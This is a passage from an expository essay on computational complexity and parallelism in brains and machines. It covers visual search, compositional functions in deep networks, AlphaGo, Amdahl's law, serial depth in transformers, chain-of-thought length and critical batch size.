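Here 2ᴾ is the number of subsets of the image, 2ᴹ is the number of combinations of features that might matter, and *P*² is the worst-case number of operations for one comparison. With 100 elements and 5 features, the product is about 4 × 10³⁵ operations, which would take 13 trillion years at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

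Tsotsos then reduces the cost by four means, each of which has a counterpart in the visual system:

1. A neuron early in the visual system responds only to a limited patch of the image, called its receptive field. If a candidate must be a single patch, there are about *P* places to centre it and √*P* sizes to choose from, which makes *P* to the power 1.5 candidates. For 100 elements, about 10³⁰ subsets become 1,000 patches.
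2. Successive layers represent the image at fewer and fewer locations, like the levels of a pyramid. A search can start with the few locations at the top, which lowers *P* itself.
3. Attention picks out one patch or a small group of patches and ignores the rest.
4. The task makes only some features relevant. Someone looking for a red coat can ignore texture, so *M* falls to a smaller number *M*′.

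The search now takes on the order of 2 to the power *M*′ times *P* to the power 3.5 operations. The times in the table are for five features, two of them relevant, and omit constant factors. They also omit depth, so a brain with millisecond steps would take somewhat longer on the small images.

| Image elements | Brute force, operations | Patches and relevant features, operations | Time at 10⁹ a second | Time at 10¹⁵ a second |
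|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 × 10³⁵ | 4 × 10⁷ | 0.04 seconds | under a microsecond |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10³⁰⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 2 minutes | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 10,000 | about 10³⁰²⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 5 days | 0.4 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | over 10 to the power 300,000 | 4 × 10²¹ | 130,000 years | 46 days |

No hardware could make the searches in the brute-force column practical. In the other column, faster hardware cuts the time for 10,000 elements from five days to less than half a second. But even 10¹⁵ operations a second isn't enough for a million elements, about the number of nerve fibres from one eye. Removing the exponential growth still leaves too much computation, so the layers and attention have to reduce *P* as well.

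A drawback of attention is that it makes part of the work serial. If the chosen patch doesn't contain the target, the system must try other patches one at a time. If a pattern, such as a constellation or a flock of birds, doesn't fit in one patch, the system may have to piece it together from partial matches, which also takes several steps.

Layered processing also makes it harder to separate neighbouring objects and recover their exact positions, because each neuron sends its signal to several neurons in the next layer, and each of those pools signals from many below. In Tsotsos's Selective Tuning model of attention, a pass back down through the layers follows the strongest response to its source and suppresses whatever surrounds it. Another upward pass then processes the selected object with less interference. One pass may be enough to name a single clear object, but tasks that need precise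 locations take more.

Knowledge of the target helps most. Tsotsos (1989), in *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks*, proved that when the task guides the search, the time grows only linearly with the number of items on display. This knowledge can be as specific as the target's size or as general as what scenes usually look like.

### Is the matching problem really exponential?

The same 1989 paper contains a proof that unguided matching is NP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and finding one for any of them would give one for all. *A New Proof of the NP-Completeness of Visual Match* (Rensink, 1989) gives a simpler proof based on the knapsack problem, the problem of deciding whether some selection of items fits in a bag of limited size and is worth at least a given amount.

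Van Rooij (2003), in *Tractable Cognition*, describes a simplified version of the matching task. Each pixel has two numbers: the difference in brightness between the test image and the goal, and the product of the two brightnesses. A match is a set of pixels whose differences add up to no more than some limit and whose products add up to at least some minimum. If the searcher knows which pixels belong to the object, it can check for a match by adding up their numbers once. Otherwise any subset of pixels might be a match, and even a five-by-five image has about 33 million subsets.

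The computer scientist Paul Kube (1991), in *Unbounded visual search is not both biologically plausible and NP-Complete*, objected that nobody has to try all the subsets. His method goes through the pixels one at a time and fills in a table. Let *F*(*i*, *j*) be the highest total product that any selection from the first *i* pixels can reach with a total difference of at most *j*. Then

*F*(*i*, *j*) = the larger of *F*(*i* − 1, *j*) and *productᵢ* + *F*(*i* − 1, *j* − *differenceᵢ*)

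The two options are to leave pixel *i* out or put it in. This is Bellman's method for the firm's budget, with brightness difference in place of money. If brightness has *L* levels, the table needs at most about *P*² × *L* entries. For 100 pixels and 256 levels, that is about 2.6 million.

This is consistent with the proof. Complexity theorists measure the size of a problem by the number of digits needed to write it down, and the number of brightness levels grows exponentially with the number of digits used to record brightness. The problem is therefore hard only if brightness is recorded with enormous precision. Luo puts the precision of neurons at 1 part in 100 at best, so *L* would be about 100 and Kube's table would stay small.

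Tsotsos replied in *Is complexity theory appropriate for analyzing biological systems?* (1991). According to his later review, he accepted that such methods are valid but objected that they rely on elements with no biological counterpart and that their running times don't resemble human performance. He may well be right, since nobody has found anything like Kube's table in the visual cortex. But the proof no longer shows that matching must take exponential time at realistic levels of precision, and the case against unguided vision now depends on a judgement about which methods neurons can carry out. Van Rooij agrees with Kube on the mathematics and quotes Tsotsos's admission that his earlier statement "sweeps much under the rug".

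Who was right hardly matters to the dispute about parallelism, because Kube's table and Tsotsos's patches both remove the exponential growth by reorganising the calculation, and a serial computer could use either.

### Functions built from small parts

Receptive fields work because the parts of an object usually lie next to one another. Tomaso Poggio of MIT and colleagues proved a more general result in *Why and When Can Deep-but Not Shallow-Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2017). A function of eight variables, for example, can have the shape of a tree, in which four small functions each combine two of the variables, two more combine those four results in pairs, and a last one combines the final two results. A judgement about a face might work this way, combining edges into eyes and a mouth, and those into an expression.

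For *d* variables, smoothness *s* and an error of *ε*, a shallow network (one hidden layer) needs as many units as the general limit on stored values, on the order of (1/*ε*) to the power *d*/*s*. A deep network with the same tree shape as the function needs only on the order of

(*d* − 1) × (1/*ε*) to the power 2/*s*

With *d* = 8, *s* = 1 and an error of a tenth, the shallow network needs 10⁸ units and the deep one needs 700. The deep network's tree has seven parts, and each part is a function of only two variables and takes about 10² units. With 100 variables, the shallow network needs 10¹⁰⁰ units and the deep one needs 9,900. The deep network's exponent depends on the number of inputs to each part, not on the total number of variables.

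The theorem applies only if the network's connections include the function's tree. It shows that suitable weights exist but gives no method for finding them. It also omits constant factors, and errors made in the lower parts can grow on their way up.

This kind of structure also reduces the number of observations needed. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber showed in *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function* (2020) that a well-fitted deep network learns such a function at a rate set by the function's parts, apart from logarithmic factors. If *s* = 1, halving the squared error takes four times as much data when each part has two inputs, and 64 times as much for an arbitrary function of 10 variables.

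A function may also depend on only a few of its variables, or the data may vary in only a few ways. Phillip Pope and colleagues estimated in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) that photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, vary along only about 26 to 43 dimensions, although each contains 150,528 numbers. This reduction alone doesn't explain successful learning, because at 43 dimensions and *s* = 1, halving the squared error still takes about six million times as much data by Stone's rate. The images must have further regularities, and a plausible one is that they are composed of small parts.

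People's learning also seems to depend on structure. *Tractability and the computational mind* (Szymanik and Verbrugge, 2018) describes experiments from 1961 in which Roger Shepard and colleagues taught people categories of objects with three yes/no features. Each category contained four of the eight possible objects. People learned a category quickly when a single feature defined it, more slowly when it depended on whether two features agreed, and most slowly when an object belonged only if it had an even number of the three features. If they had simply memorised the members, all the categories should have been about equally hard.

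The psychologist Jacob Feldman later measured each category by the length of the shortest logical formula that describes it. The easiest needs one term and the hardest needs ten. In a larger set that included 76 new categories, formula length explained half of the variation in difficulty. This is only moderate evidence, but it fits a learner that looks for short descriptions better than one that stores every combination.

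### Approximate answers and typical cases

Many everyday problems don't require the best answer. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, used the word "satisficing" for searching only until an option is good enough. Accepting such an answer can reduce computing time exponentially. In the travelling-salesman problem, if going directly between two cities is never longer than a detour, a method Nicos Christofides published in 1976 always finds, in polynomial time, a trip at most 50 percent longer than the shortest.

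Approximation doesn't always help. If the distances between cities are arbitrary, finding a trip within any fixed multiple of the shortest is as hard as finding the shortest. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham also argue that heuristics don't explain how people solve an intractable problem, since a heuristic doesn't solve that problem. If people use a shortcut, the theory should specify exactly what the shortcut computes. On this view, approximation is another kind of restriction, and psychologists have to find out which easier problem the mind solves instead.

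Cases that arise in practice may also be easier than the worst ones. In *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (1992), David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque studied the satisfiability problem on random formulas with three variables per clause. Formulas with few clauses per variable were easy because many settings of the variables make them true, and those with many were easy because contradictions appear quickly. The hard ones clustered around 4.3 clauses per variable. Programs now routinely solve formulas from chip design with a million variables, but they can fail on random formulas with a few hundred variables near that ratio.

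But typical cases aren't automatically easy. As van Rooij points out, finding a particular subset by trying subsets in turn takes about half as many attempts on average as in the worst case, which is still exponential. Typical cases help only if they have something in common that a method can use.

### The tractable cognition thesis

These savings suggest a test for theories of the mind. Van Rooij calls it the tractable cognition thesis: since a brain has limited time and space, it can compute only functions that are tractable. Many cognitive scientists take "tractable" to mean computable in polynomial time. Van Rooij thinks this excludes too much, and prefers the looser condition that Besold and Robere also propose. Formally, a problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in time

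*f*(*k*) × *n*ᶜ

where *n* is the size of the problem, *k* is the quantity that should stay small, *c* is a constant, and *f* may grow as fast as it likes. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* proposes this as the definition of tractability for cognitive science.

The satisfiability problem is a simple example. Checking every setting of *k* variables in a formula of length *n* takes about *n* × 2ᵏ steps, so a formula of 1,000 symbols with only three different variables takes about 8,000. Szymanik and Verbrugge also give the example of a salesman whose cities all lie on a circle, where the shortest trip goes around it. Vladimir Deineko and colleagues found a method whose exponential part depends only on the number *k* of cities inside the outer boundary. It takes about 2ᵏ × *k*² × *n* steps for *n* cities. For 30 cities with five inside the boundary, that is about 24,000 steps, compared with about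 10¹² for the general method.

Analogy is an example from psychology. In the best-known theory of how people match one situation to another, the matching is intractable in general. According to *Why is a raven like a writing desk?*, a student thesis, van Rooij and colleagues proved that it becomes tractable if the number of objects being matched is small. This condition seems realistic, since people rarely compare situations with dozens of parts at once.

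The definition admits methods that are too slow to use. Van Rooij analyses the problem of finding the best order in which to consult cues when comparing *m* objects, and gives a method whose time is polynomial in the number of cues but multiplied by the factorial of 2ᵐ. For five objects this factor is the factorial of 32, about 2.6 × 10³⁵, and she admits that the method is useless even then. Besides proving tractability formally, researchers therefore need to show that *f* grows slowly enough and that *k* is small in real life. Otherwise almost any theory will satisfy the thesis.

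A fixed-parameter method also makes parallel hardware more useful. If *f* is 2ᵏ, a million times more hardware still adds only about 20 variables, but it adds them to *k* rather than to the size of the whole problem. That is a large gain if *k* is around 5 or 10 in daily life.

### Go

The board game Go was long the standard example of a search in which brains beat computers. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 10³⁶⁰ ways to play. One argument in online debates around 2010 was that the brain, slow and massively parallel, must be especially efficient in exponentially large search spaces. The evidence given was that the brain switches its circuit elements 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ times a second and a desktop graphics chip already did so more than 10¹⁸ times, yet no program could beat the best human players even on a supercomputer.

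By this argument's own figures, the brain's success owes more to how it learns than to its parallelism, because the computer already had more raw switching power. Hardware alone would not have been enough, since a machine that examined 10¹⁵ positions a second could look only six moves ahead in a second, and one a million times faster could look only eight.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. David Silver and colleagues had described an earlier version that January in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. The program used two kinds of neural network. One, trained on 30 million positions from human games, suggested promising moves. The other, trained on games the program played against itself, estimated from a position alone which side was likely to win.

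The number of positions in an exhaustive search is the number of moves at each turn raised to the power of the number of turns. The first network makes the base smaller, and the second makes the exponent smaller. If a program considers 5 moves at each turn instead of 250, looking 20 turns ahead takes about 10¹⁴ positions instead of 10⁴⁸. The program then estimates the winner instead of playing out the remaining turns. The number of positions still grows exponentially with each further turn, but the program no longer has to look far ahead.

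Comparing versions of the program separates the effects of learning from those of hardware. Silver and colleagues rated the versions on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

| Version | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, one machine | 8 graphics chips | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 176 graphics chips | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network with no look-ahead | one evaluation per move | 3,055 |

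Using 22 times as many graphics chips raised AlphaGo's rating by 250 points. The best older program in the comparison scored more than 900 points below the one-machine AlphaGo, though it also ran on weaker hardware. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) gives cleaner evidence. It describes DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself. Running on 4 of Google's AI chips, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which used 48. Its network alone, choosing each move without looking ahead, played nearly as well as the 2016 program did with 176 graphics chips.

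So learned evaluation contributed most during play, but the learning itself required parallel hardware. In its first three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulated continuations for each move. If a game lasts about 200 moves and each evaluation takes about 10¹⁰ operations, the total is around 1.6 × 10²² operations. A serial processor running a billion operations a second would need about 500,000 years, while a machine running at the brain's estimated rate would need six months. Training such a program would be impractical without a speedup of this size, but 10²² operations is still tiny compared with the 10³⁶⁰ ways to play Go.

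The programs haven't solved Go. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that under one common version of the rules, finding perfect moves on boards of arbitrary size takes exponential time in the worst case. A learned evaluation also fails on unfamiliar cases. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, a freely available program stronger than any human. The attacker would lose to amateurs, but they reported that it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo by steering them into unusual positions that KataGo misjudges.

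### Finding the structure may be just as hard

The strongest objection to this account is that something has to find the structure first. If the visual system has the right layers, or a network has the right weights, evolution or training must have found them among exponentially many alternatives. The exponential search may therefore only have moved to evolution or training.

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, turn this into a theorem. They examine three theories on which evolution has equipped the mind with methods that always run quickly. In the first, people make the best use of limited computing resources. In the second, they choose from a set of simple rules of thumb. In the third, the mind consists of many specialised modules. Rich and colleagues describe evolution's task as follows:

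1. There is a set of situations, a set of possible actions, and a score for how good each action is in each situation.
2. There is a class of possible minds, each of which selects actions quickly.
3. The task is to find a mind in the class whose average score reaches a given threshold. The threshold may be low, so "good enough" counts.

A proof that translates a known hard problem into this task shows that it is intractable for all three theories. By contrast, a mind that tries every action and picks the best has a short program that is the same in every environment. That program is easy to find, but running it takes too long. The hard computation can fall on the individual or on evolution, but in general it doesn't disappear. Under standard assumptions, the randomness of mutation doesn't help either, because random search can't solve in polynomial time a problem that no deterministic method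 can.

Stephen Judd proved in the 1980s that finding weights that make a given neural network fit a given set of examples is also intractable in general, even for shallow networks.

Structure can exist and still be hard to find. Suppose each observation consists of 100 yes/no values and a label that records whether an even number of ten particular values are "yes". The learner isn't told which ten. The rule has a tree structure of the kind in Poggio's theorem, since a chain or tree of two-input functions can compute it. About 44 observations contain enough information to identify the ten values. But there are 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten values out of 100, and knowing nine of the right ones doesn't help predict the label, because the tenth can always reverse it. If the labels contain no errors, an algebraic method finds the rule quickly. If some labels are wrong, that method fails, and no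 known alternative stays fast as the number of relevant values grows. Boaz Barak and colleagues found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that ordinary neural network training learns such rules, but the number of steps grows roughly as *n* to a power proportional to *k*, where *n* is the total number of values and *k* is the number of relevant ones.

In this example, parallel hardware makes the search fast with ten relevant values but not with twenty. Testing every set of ten on 44 observations takes less than 10¹⁶ operations, or about eight seconds at 10¹⁵ operations a second and about three months on the serial processor. With twenty relevant values, the same test would take the parallel machine more than 20 years.

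Real data must be easier to learn from than this, because networks do learn from them. Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and colleagues suggest why in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2024). They generate artificial data in which a class consists of features, each feature consists of smaller features, and so on down to the inputs, with several interchangeable versions of each feature. A deep network learns the task once it has enough data to detect the weak correlation between the smallest features and the class, which the even-number rule lacks. If each feature has two parts and four interchangeable versions, the number of examples needed per class grows as the square of the input size, and is about a million for an input with 1,024 elements.

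Work from 2025 extends this account. *Learning Curves Theory for Hierarchically Compositional Data with Power-Law Distributed Features*, by Cagnetta and colleagues, models data in which some features are common and others rare, as words are in a language. In classification, the error then falls as a power of the amount of data, so improvement is steady but slow. *Position* attributes deep networks' success to functions made of small parts. It also shows that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has this structure, so the even-number rule has it too. According to the paper, whether training can find the structure is still largely an open question.

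The theorems about evolution and training both concern arbitrary cases. Rich and colleagues prove that no efficient process could produce a good mind for every possible environment, but not that producing one for ours was hard. They suggest that the world may be "friendly" to both thinking and evolution, while conceding that this isn't yet an explanation. In the artificial hierarchies, a partly correct solution does better than none, which is one form that friendliness could take. Evolution plausibly had the same advantage, since light-sensitive cells are useful to an animal before it has anything like an eye. The objection therefore shows that appealing to evolution or training doesn't settle the matter. It doesn't restore the case for parallelism, because no parallel hardware, including a planet full of organisms, could search through every possible mind.

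### How structure and parallelism work together

The regularities that remove exponential growth often also make a problem easy to divide among many units, so parallelism is still useful.

A function of eight variables structured as a balanced binary tree has seven parts. Four need only the original variables, so they can run at the same time. The next two can run after those, and the last one after that. With 1,024 variables there are 1,023 parts but only ten rounds, as when adding 1,024 numbers in pairs. The work grows in proportion to the number of variables, but the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of that number, so extra hardware continues to speed up large problems.

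Patches of an image are easier still, because a unit processing one corner needs no input from a unit processing another. For the million nerve fibres from one eye, there are about 10⁹ patches of all sizes and positions. A brain could give each patch its own neuron and use only about 1 percent of its 86 billion neurons. It could not do this for the 10¹² pairs of points in Feldman's example, let alone for every subset of points. The brain can therefore search exhaustively in parallel, but only where locality has already limited the number of candidates.

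Convolutional networks, the programs usually used for image recognition until recently, go further by applying the same small set of weights at every position. An image with 20 times as many picture elements, or pixels, takes about 20 times as much work, whereas work proportional to *P* to the power 3.5 would rise 36,000 times. The work grows this slowly because the network uses a few fixed patch sizes and learns in advance what to look for. Sharing weights also suits AI chips, which reach full speed only if they reuse each number they fetch. The brain can't share weights, so it needs a separate set of synapses for each position, but its connections can stay short.

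*Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* argues that faster graphics chips let programs handle images of a useful size but did not make vision tractable in general. In psychology, the philosopher Peter Carruthers, whom Rich and colleagues quote, argued that the mind must split its tasks into problems that can be "processed separately (and preferably in parallel)".

Some visual questions are hard to divide this way. No single patch shows whether two dots lie on the same line in a tangle of curves, because the answer depends on the whole course of the line. In *Curve Tracing: A Possible Basic Operation in the Perception of Spatial Relations* (1986), Pierre Jolicoeur, Shimon Ullman and Marilynn Mackay found that people take longer to answer when the dots are farther apart along the curve, even if the straight-line distance between them is the same. People seem to follow the line from one dot toward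 the other, and neurons that respond to the rest of the picture can't do that for them.

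## Problems that resist parallel computation

Tracing a curve takes time because each stretch of the line shows only where to look next. Most computations contain some steps that can't start until an earlier one finishes, and even when these steps are a small share of the total, they limit the speedup from parallel hardware.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out this limit in 1967. Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours, and one of those hours consists of steps that must run one after another. A hundred processors can share the other 99 hours and finish them in just under an hour, so the whole job takes about two hours, a speedup of 50. A million processors would finish the shared part in a third of a second, but the job would still take an hour. If *s* is the serial share of the work and *p* is the number of processors,

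speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*p*)

This can never exceed 1/*s*, so 1 percent of serial work caps the speedup at 100.

John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, replied in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) that people who get a bigger machine rarely run the same job on it. A weather forecaster with a thousand processors uses a finer map instead of finishing the old forecast sooner. The serial part, such as loading the program, often hardly grows with the size of the problem. If a machine with *p* processors spends a share *s* of its time on serial steps, the speedup is *s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*, which is how many times as long a single processor would need to do the same enlarged job.

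| Processors | Speedup, same job (Amdahl, *s* = 1%) | Speedup, enlarged job (Gustafson, *s* = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 990 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99 | 990,000 |

Gustafson's group measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 for three enlarged simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors.

The two formulas don't conflict, because Amdahl's fixes the problem size and Gustafson's fixes the running time. How much larger a problem a bigger machine can solve in the same time depends on how fast the work grows with problem size. Doubling the processors lets a method that takes *n*³ operations handle a problem 26 percent larger, while an exhaustive search gains only one yes/no variable. Gustafson's reply is therefore a good defence of parallel hardware when the work grows polynomially, but not when it grows exponentially.

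### Inherently serial problems

In some problems nearly every step depends on an earlier one. A simple example is Rule 110, a cellular automaton in which a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step according to a fixed rule. A cell becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it and its right neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. Starting from a single 1 and leaving out the surrounding zeros, the successive rows are 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001.

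Suppose the task is to find the value of one cell in row *N*. All the cells in a row can update at once, but only after the row above is complete. Going row by row takes about *N*² updates in *N* sequential steps. A machine with roughly the brain's parallelism and speed, 10¹² operations at once in steps of a millisecond, would need a second for 1,000 rows. A serial processor doing a billion operations a second would need a millisecond. The parallel machine only catches up at a million rows, where both take about 17 minutes.

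More hardware can reduce the number of steps. A cell's value *k* rows later depends only on the 2*k* + 1 cells around its position, so a machine that stores the answer for every pattern of those cells can jump *k* rows at a time. But the table needs 2 to the power 2*k* + 1 entries, and each extra row skipped quadruples its size. Jumping 20 rows takes about 2 trillion entries, and jumping 30 takes about a million times as many. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) describes the same tradeoff in neural networks, which can often use fewer layers only if they have exponentially more units.

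Some automata that look just as serial have a much better shortcut. In Rule 90, a new cell is 1 if exactly one of the two neighbours of the cell above it is 1. To find the value of a cell a million rows down, a formula picks out certain cells in the starting row, and the distant cell is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Processors working in pairs can count the 1s in about 20 rounds.

A fast parallel method for predicting Rule 110 would give a fast parallel method for every problem that a serial computer can solve in polynomial time. Fast here means that polynomially many processors finish in a number of steps that grows only like a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. This follows from Turlough Neary and Damien Woods's 2006 proof that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, which means that it is a polynomial-time problem and that a fast parallel procedure can translate every other polynomial-time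 problem into it. Matthew Cook had already proved that Rule 110 can imitate any computer, but his imitation was exponentially slow, too slow to prove P-completeness.

Most theorists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Liu and colleagues state it as an assumption, as does everyone else who calls a problem inherently serial. Parallel hardware can still speed up such problems. Rule 110 runs about *N* times faster with enough processors to update a whole row at once, but adding more processors doesn't make it much faster than that.

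### Serial depth in language models

Transformers, the neural networks behind language models, process all the words of a text at the same time, using a fixed number of layers, often a few dozen, regardless of the text's length. Older recurrent networks read one word after another, so the number of sequential steps grew with the text's length. Designers switched to transformers mainly because parallel chips can train them much faster.

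Transformers compute in parallel, but their depth is limited. Theorists have shown that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size built from ordinary logic gates and majority gates. If P-complete problems lie outside TC⁰, as is widely believed, no such transformer can predict Rule 110 correctly for inputs of every length in a single pass.

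A language model gets around this by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. It produces a word, adds it to the text, and runs the longer text through all its layers again. With 80 layers, a chain of 1,000 words gives 80,000 layers in sequence, and a longer chain gives more. *Memory makes computation universal, remember?* (Garrison, 2024) illustrates why storing results matters with a unit that can only check whether a number is above zero. Alone, the unit can only answer yes or no, but it can count if it can keep its previous result and build on it.

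Repeating a computation doesn't always add depth. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from random noise and clean it up over many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network that removes the noise is limited to TC⁰, any problem the whole procedure solves reliably is also in TC⁰, even with infinitely many rounds. Their theorem assumes that the network is well trained and that the complexity of the output doesn't grow with the size of the problem. This fits the practical results: image quality stops improving at around 300 rounds, and some specially trained versions need only one to four.

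Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, tested whether limited depth causes failures. Each test was a short program of additions and forward jumps. Whether an instruction ran depended on the results of the instructions before it, so a model had to evaluate the program in order. The accuracy of transformers collapsed as the chain of dependent instructions got longer, while a one-layer recurrent network kept working for considerably longer programs. Keiblinger argues that a model with *L* layers fails once the task needs more than some constant times *L* dependent steps. He designed these programs to require serial work, so they don't show how often such chains come up in ordinary use.

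### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues think problems that resist parallel computation come up often. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important problems in machine learning, such as reasoning, decision making and predicting physical systems, requires more serial computation, not only more parallel computation. They give the example of Sudoku, where many easy puzzles and one hard puzzle may need the same total work. A solver can work on the easy puzzles in parallel, but in the hard one each blank depends on others.

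Their argument is partly theoretical. Billiard balls that bounce off one another and off walls can carry out any computation, so predicting their motion accurately is in general as serial as running a computer program. They also cite an experiment on controlling a simulated humanoid robot, in which a network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, even though the wider network had over a hundred times as many weights.

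They list three limits themselves:

1. The theorems concern worst cases. A problem may be inherently serial in general while most cases that arise in practice have a parallel shortcut.
2. A parallel method may give an approximate answer that is good enough.
3. For problems believed to need more than polynomial time, such as the satisfiability problem, the exponential amount of work matters more than the order in which a machine does it.

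The limit is a worst-case result about long chains of calculations, which weakens one of their examples. They argue that answering mathematical questions is inherently serial, because solving a grade-school word problem means working through a graph of calculations in order. But the problems in the standard grade-school collection take only two to eight steps, and a network with dozens of layers has room for eight steps in a single pass. Researchers have to measure whether a given task has long chains.

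The limit on problems beyond polynomial time matters most for the dispute about parallelism. Serial dependence is a different obstacle from the curse of dimensionality. It strengthens the argument that parallelism only gives a speedup, because the speedup is then less than the number of processors. But a faster serial processor doesn't escape exponential growth either.

### One long attempt or many short ones

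A language model can use a fixed amount of computation to generate one long chain of thought, or many shorter ones whose final answers are put to a vote. The shorter ones can run at the same time, so they finish sooner.

Whether many short attempts in parallel do as well as one long attempt depends on the problem. Suppose a puzzle has 20 yes/no steps, each of which depends on the one before, and a short attempt has room for ten and guesses the rest. It reaches the right answer about once in 1,024 tries, and a vote can't pick out that answer because each wrong answer is just as common. A single attempt twice as long solves the puzzle. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved in *Let Me Think! A Long Chain-of-Thought Can Be Worth Exponentially Many Short Ones* that the gap between one long attempt and many short ones is exponential for some problems about whether two points in a network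 are connected.

Voting helps when each attempt can finish the problem but makes random mistakes. If a question has two possible answers and each independent attempt is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of 25 attempts is right about 85 percent of the time, but that falls to about 15 percent if each attempt is right only 40 percent of the time.

Two experiments from 2025 favoured long chains of reasoning. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck trained a language model to reason for a requested length. Liu and colleagues report that, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems, longer chains beat a majority vote among shorter ones that used the same total number of words. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues made a model continue reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 50 to 57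 percent, a gain of two questions out of 30. On a set of graduate-level science questions, longer reasoning kept improving accuracy while voting levelled off. But the votes came from the model before its extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of serial steps.

Other experiments found the opposite. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, found that correct solutions were often shorter than incorrect ones to the same question, because models tend to spoil good answers when they keep revising them. In their tests, several parallel attempts scaled better than one extended attempt. Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, trained models to write eight lines of reasoning side by side and then combine them. Average accuracy on mathematics problems rose by 12.3 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 7.5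 percent for one with 7 billion. Answers took only about 7 percent longer, so the parallel version did more total work in nearly the same time, as a speedup should allow.

These results are compatible. A chain of reasoning has to be long enough to hold the steps that depend on one another, but beyond that length, more words may be as likely to add mistakes as depth. Nobody can reliably predict the length a given question needs, so people still choose the mix of long and parallel reasoning mostly by trial and error.

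### How large a training batch helps

Training on many copies of a network has a serial part too, because each update to the weights has to start from the weights that the previous update produced. The number of examples that go into one update is called the batch. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed that the number of updates needed to reach a given accuracy is roughly

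steps = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch / batch)

A gradient computed from a few examples is a noisy estimate. Averaging over a larger batch reduces the noise, so doubling a small batch nearly halves the number of training steps. But even a perfect gradient gives only the slope at the current weights. If the weights move too far in that direction, they overshoot, so training has to compute a new gradient after each modest move. However large the batch, training therefore takes at least as many steps as it would with perfect gradients.

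| Batch, relative to the critical batch | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples processed, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 101 | 1.01 |
| 1/10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. Beyond that size, adding more copies of the network mostly wastes work. The formula is equivalent to Amdahl's law. If each processor handles one example, the speedup is the same as for a job whose serial share is 1 / (1 + critical batch size), so a critical batch size of 99 examples would cap the speedup at 100.

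Real critical batches are much larger. McCandlish and colleagues found that useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of examples for recognising photographs to millions for a program that learned to play the video game Dota 2. Harder tasks have noisier gradients, so they can use more parallel hardware. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's critical batch grows as its error falls.

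Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch depends mainly on the amount of training data, so a bigger network trained on the same data can't use many more copies. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch directly at different points in the training of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. When they increased the batch along with the critical batch, the smaller model reached a slightly lower error than in its original training run, with 43 percent fewer updates.

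### What slow neurons rule out

Brains face a stricter limit on depth than computers, since a quick reaction leaves time for only about a hundred steps in sequence. A method that recognised a face in a thousand dependent steps would take a brain several seconds, too long to be useful to an animal, even if it needed far fewer operations in total than a more parallel one. A limit on steps can also increase the memory needed. A program that has to compute the sine of an angle in two ticks of a computer's clock needs an enormous table of stored answers, but with 200 ticks it can use a short formula and almost no memory.

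Some of the brain's 10¹⁵ operations a second may therefore be extra work needed to finish in so few steps. Nobody has found a method for recognising faces that takes many sequential steps but few operations in total, so the amount of extra work is unknown. But if it is large, the brain performs many more operations than its tasks require, and its massive parallelism compensates for slow parts more than it adds power.

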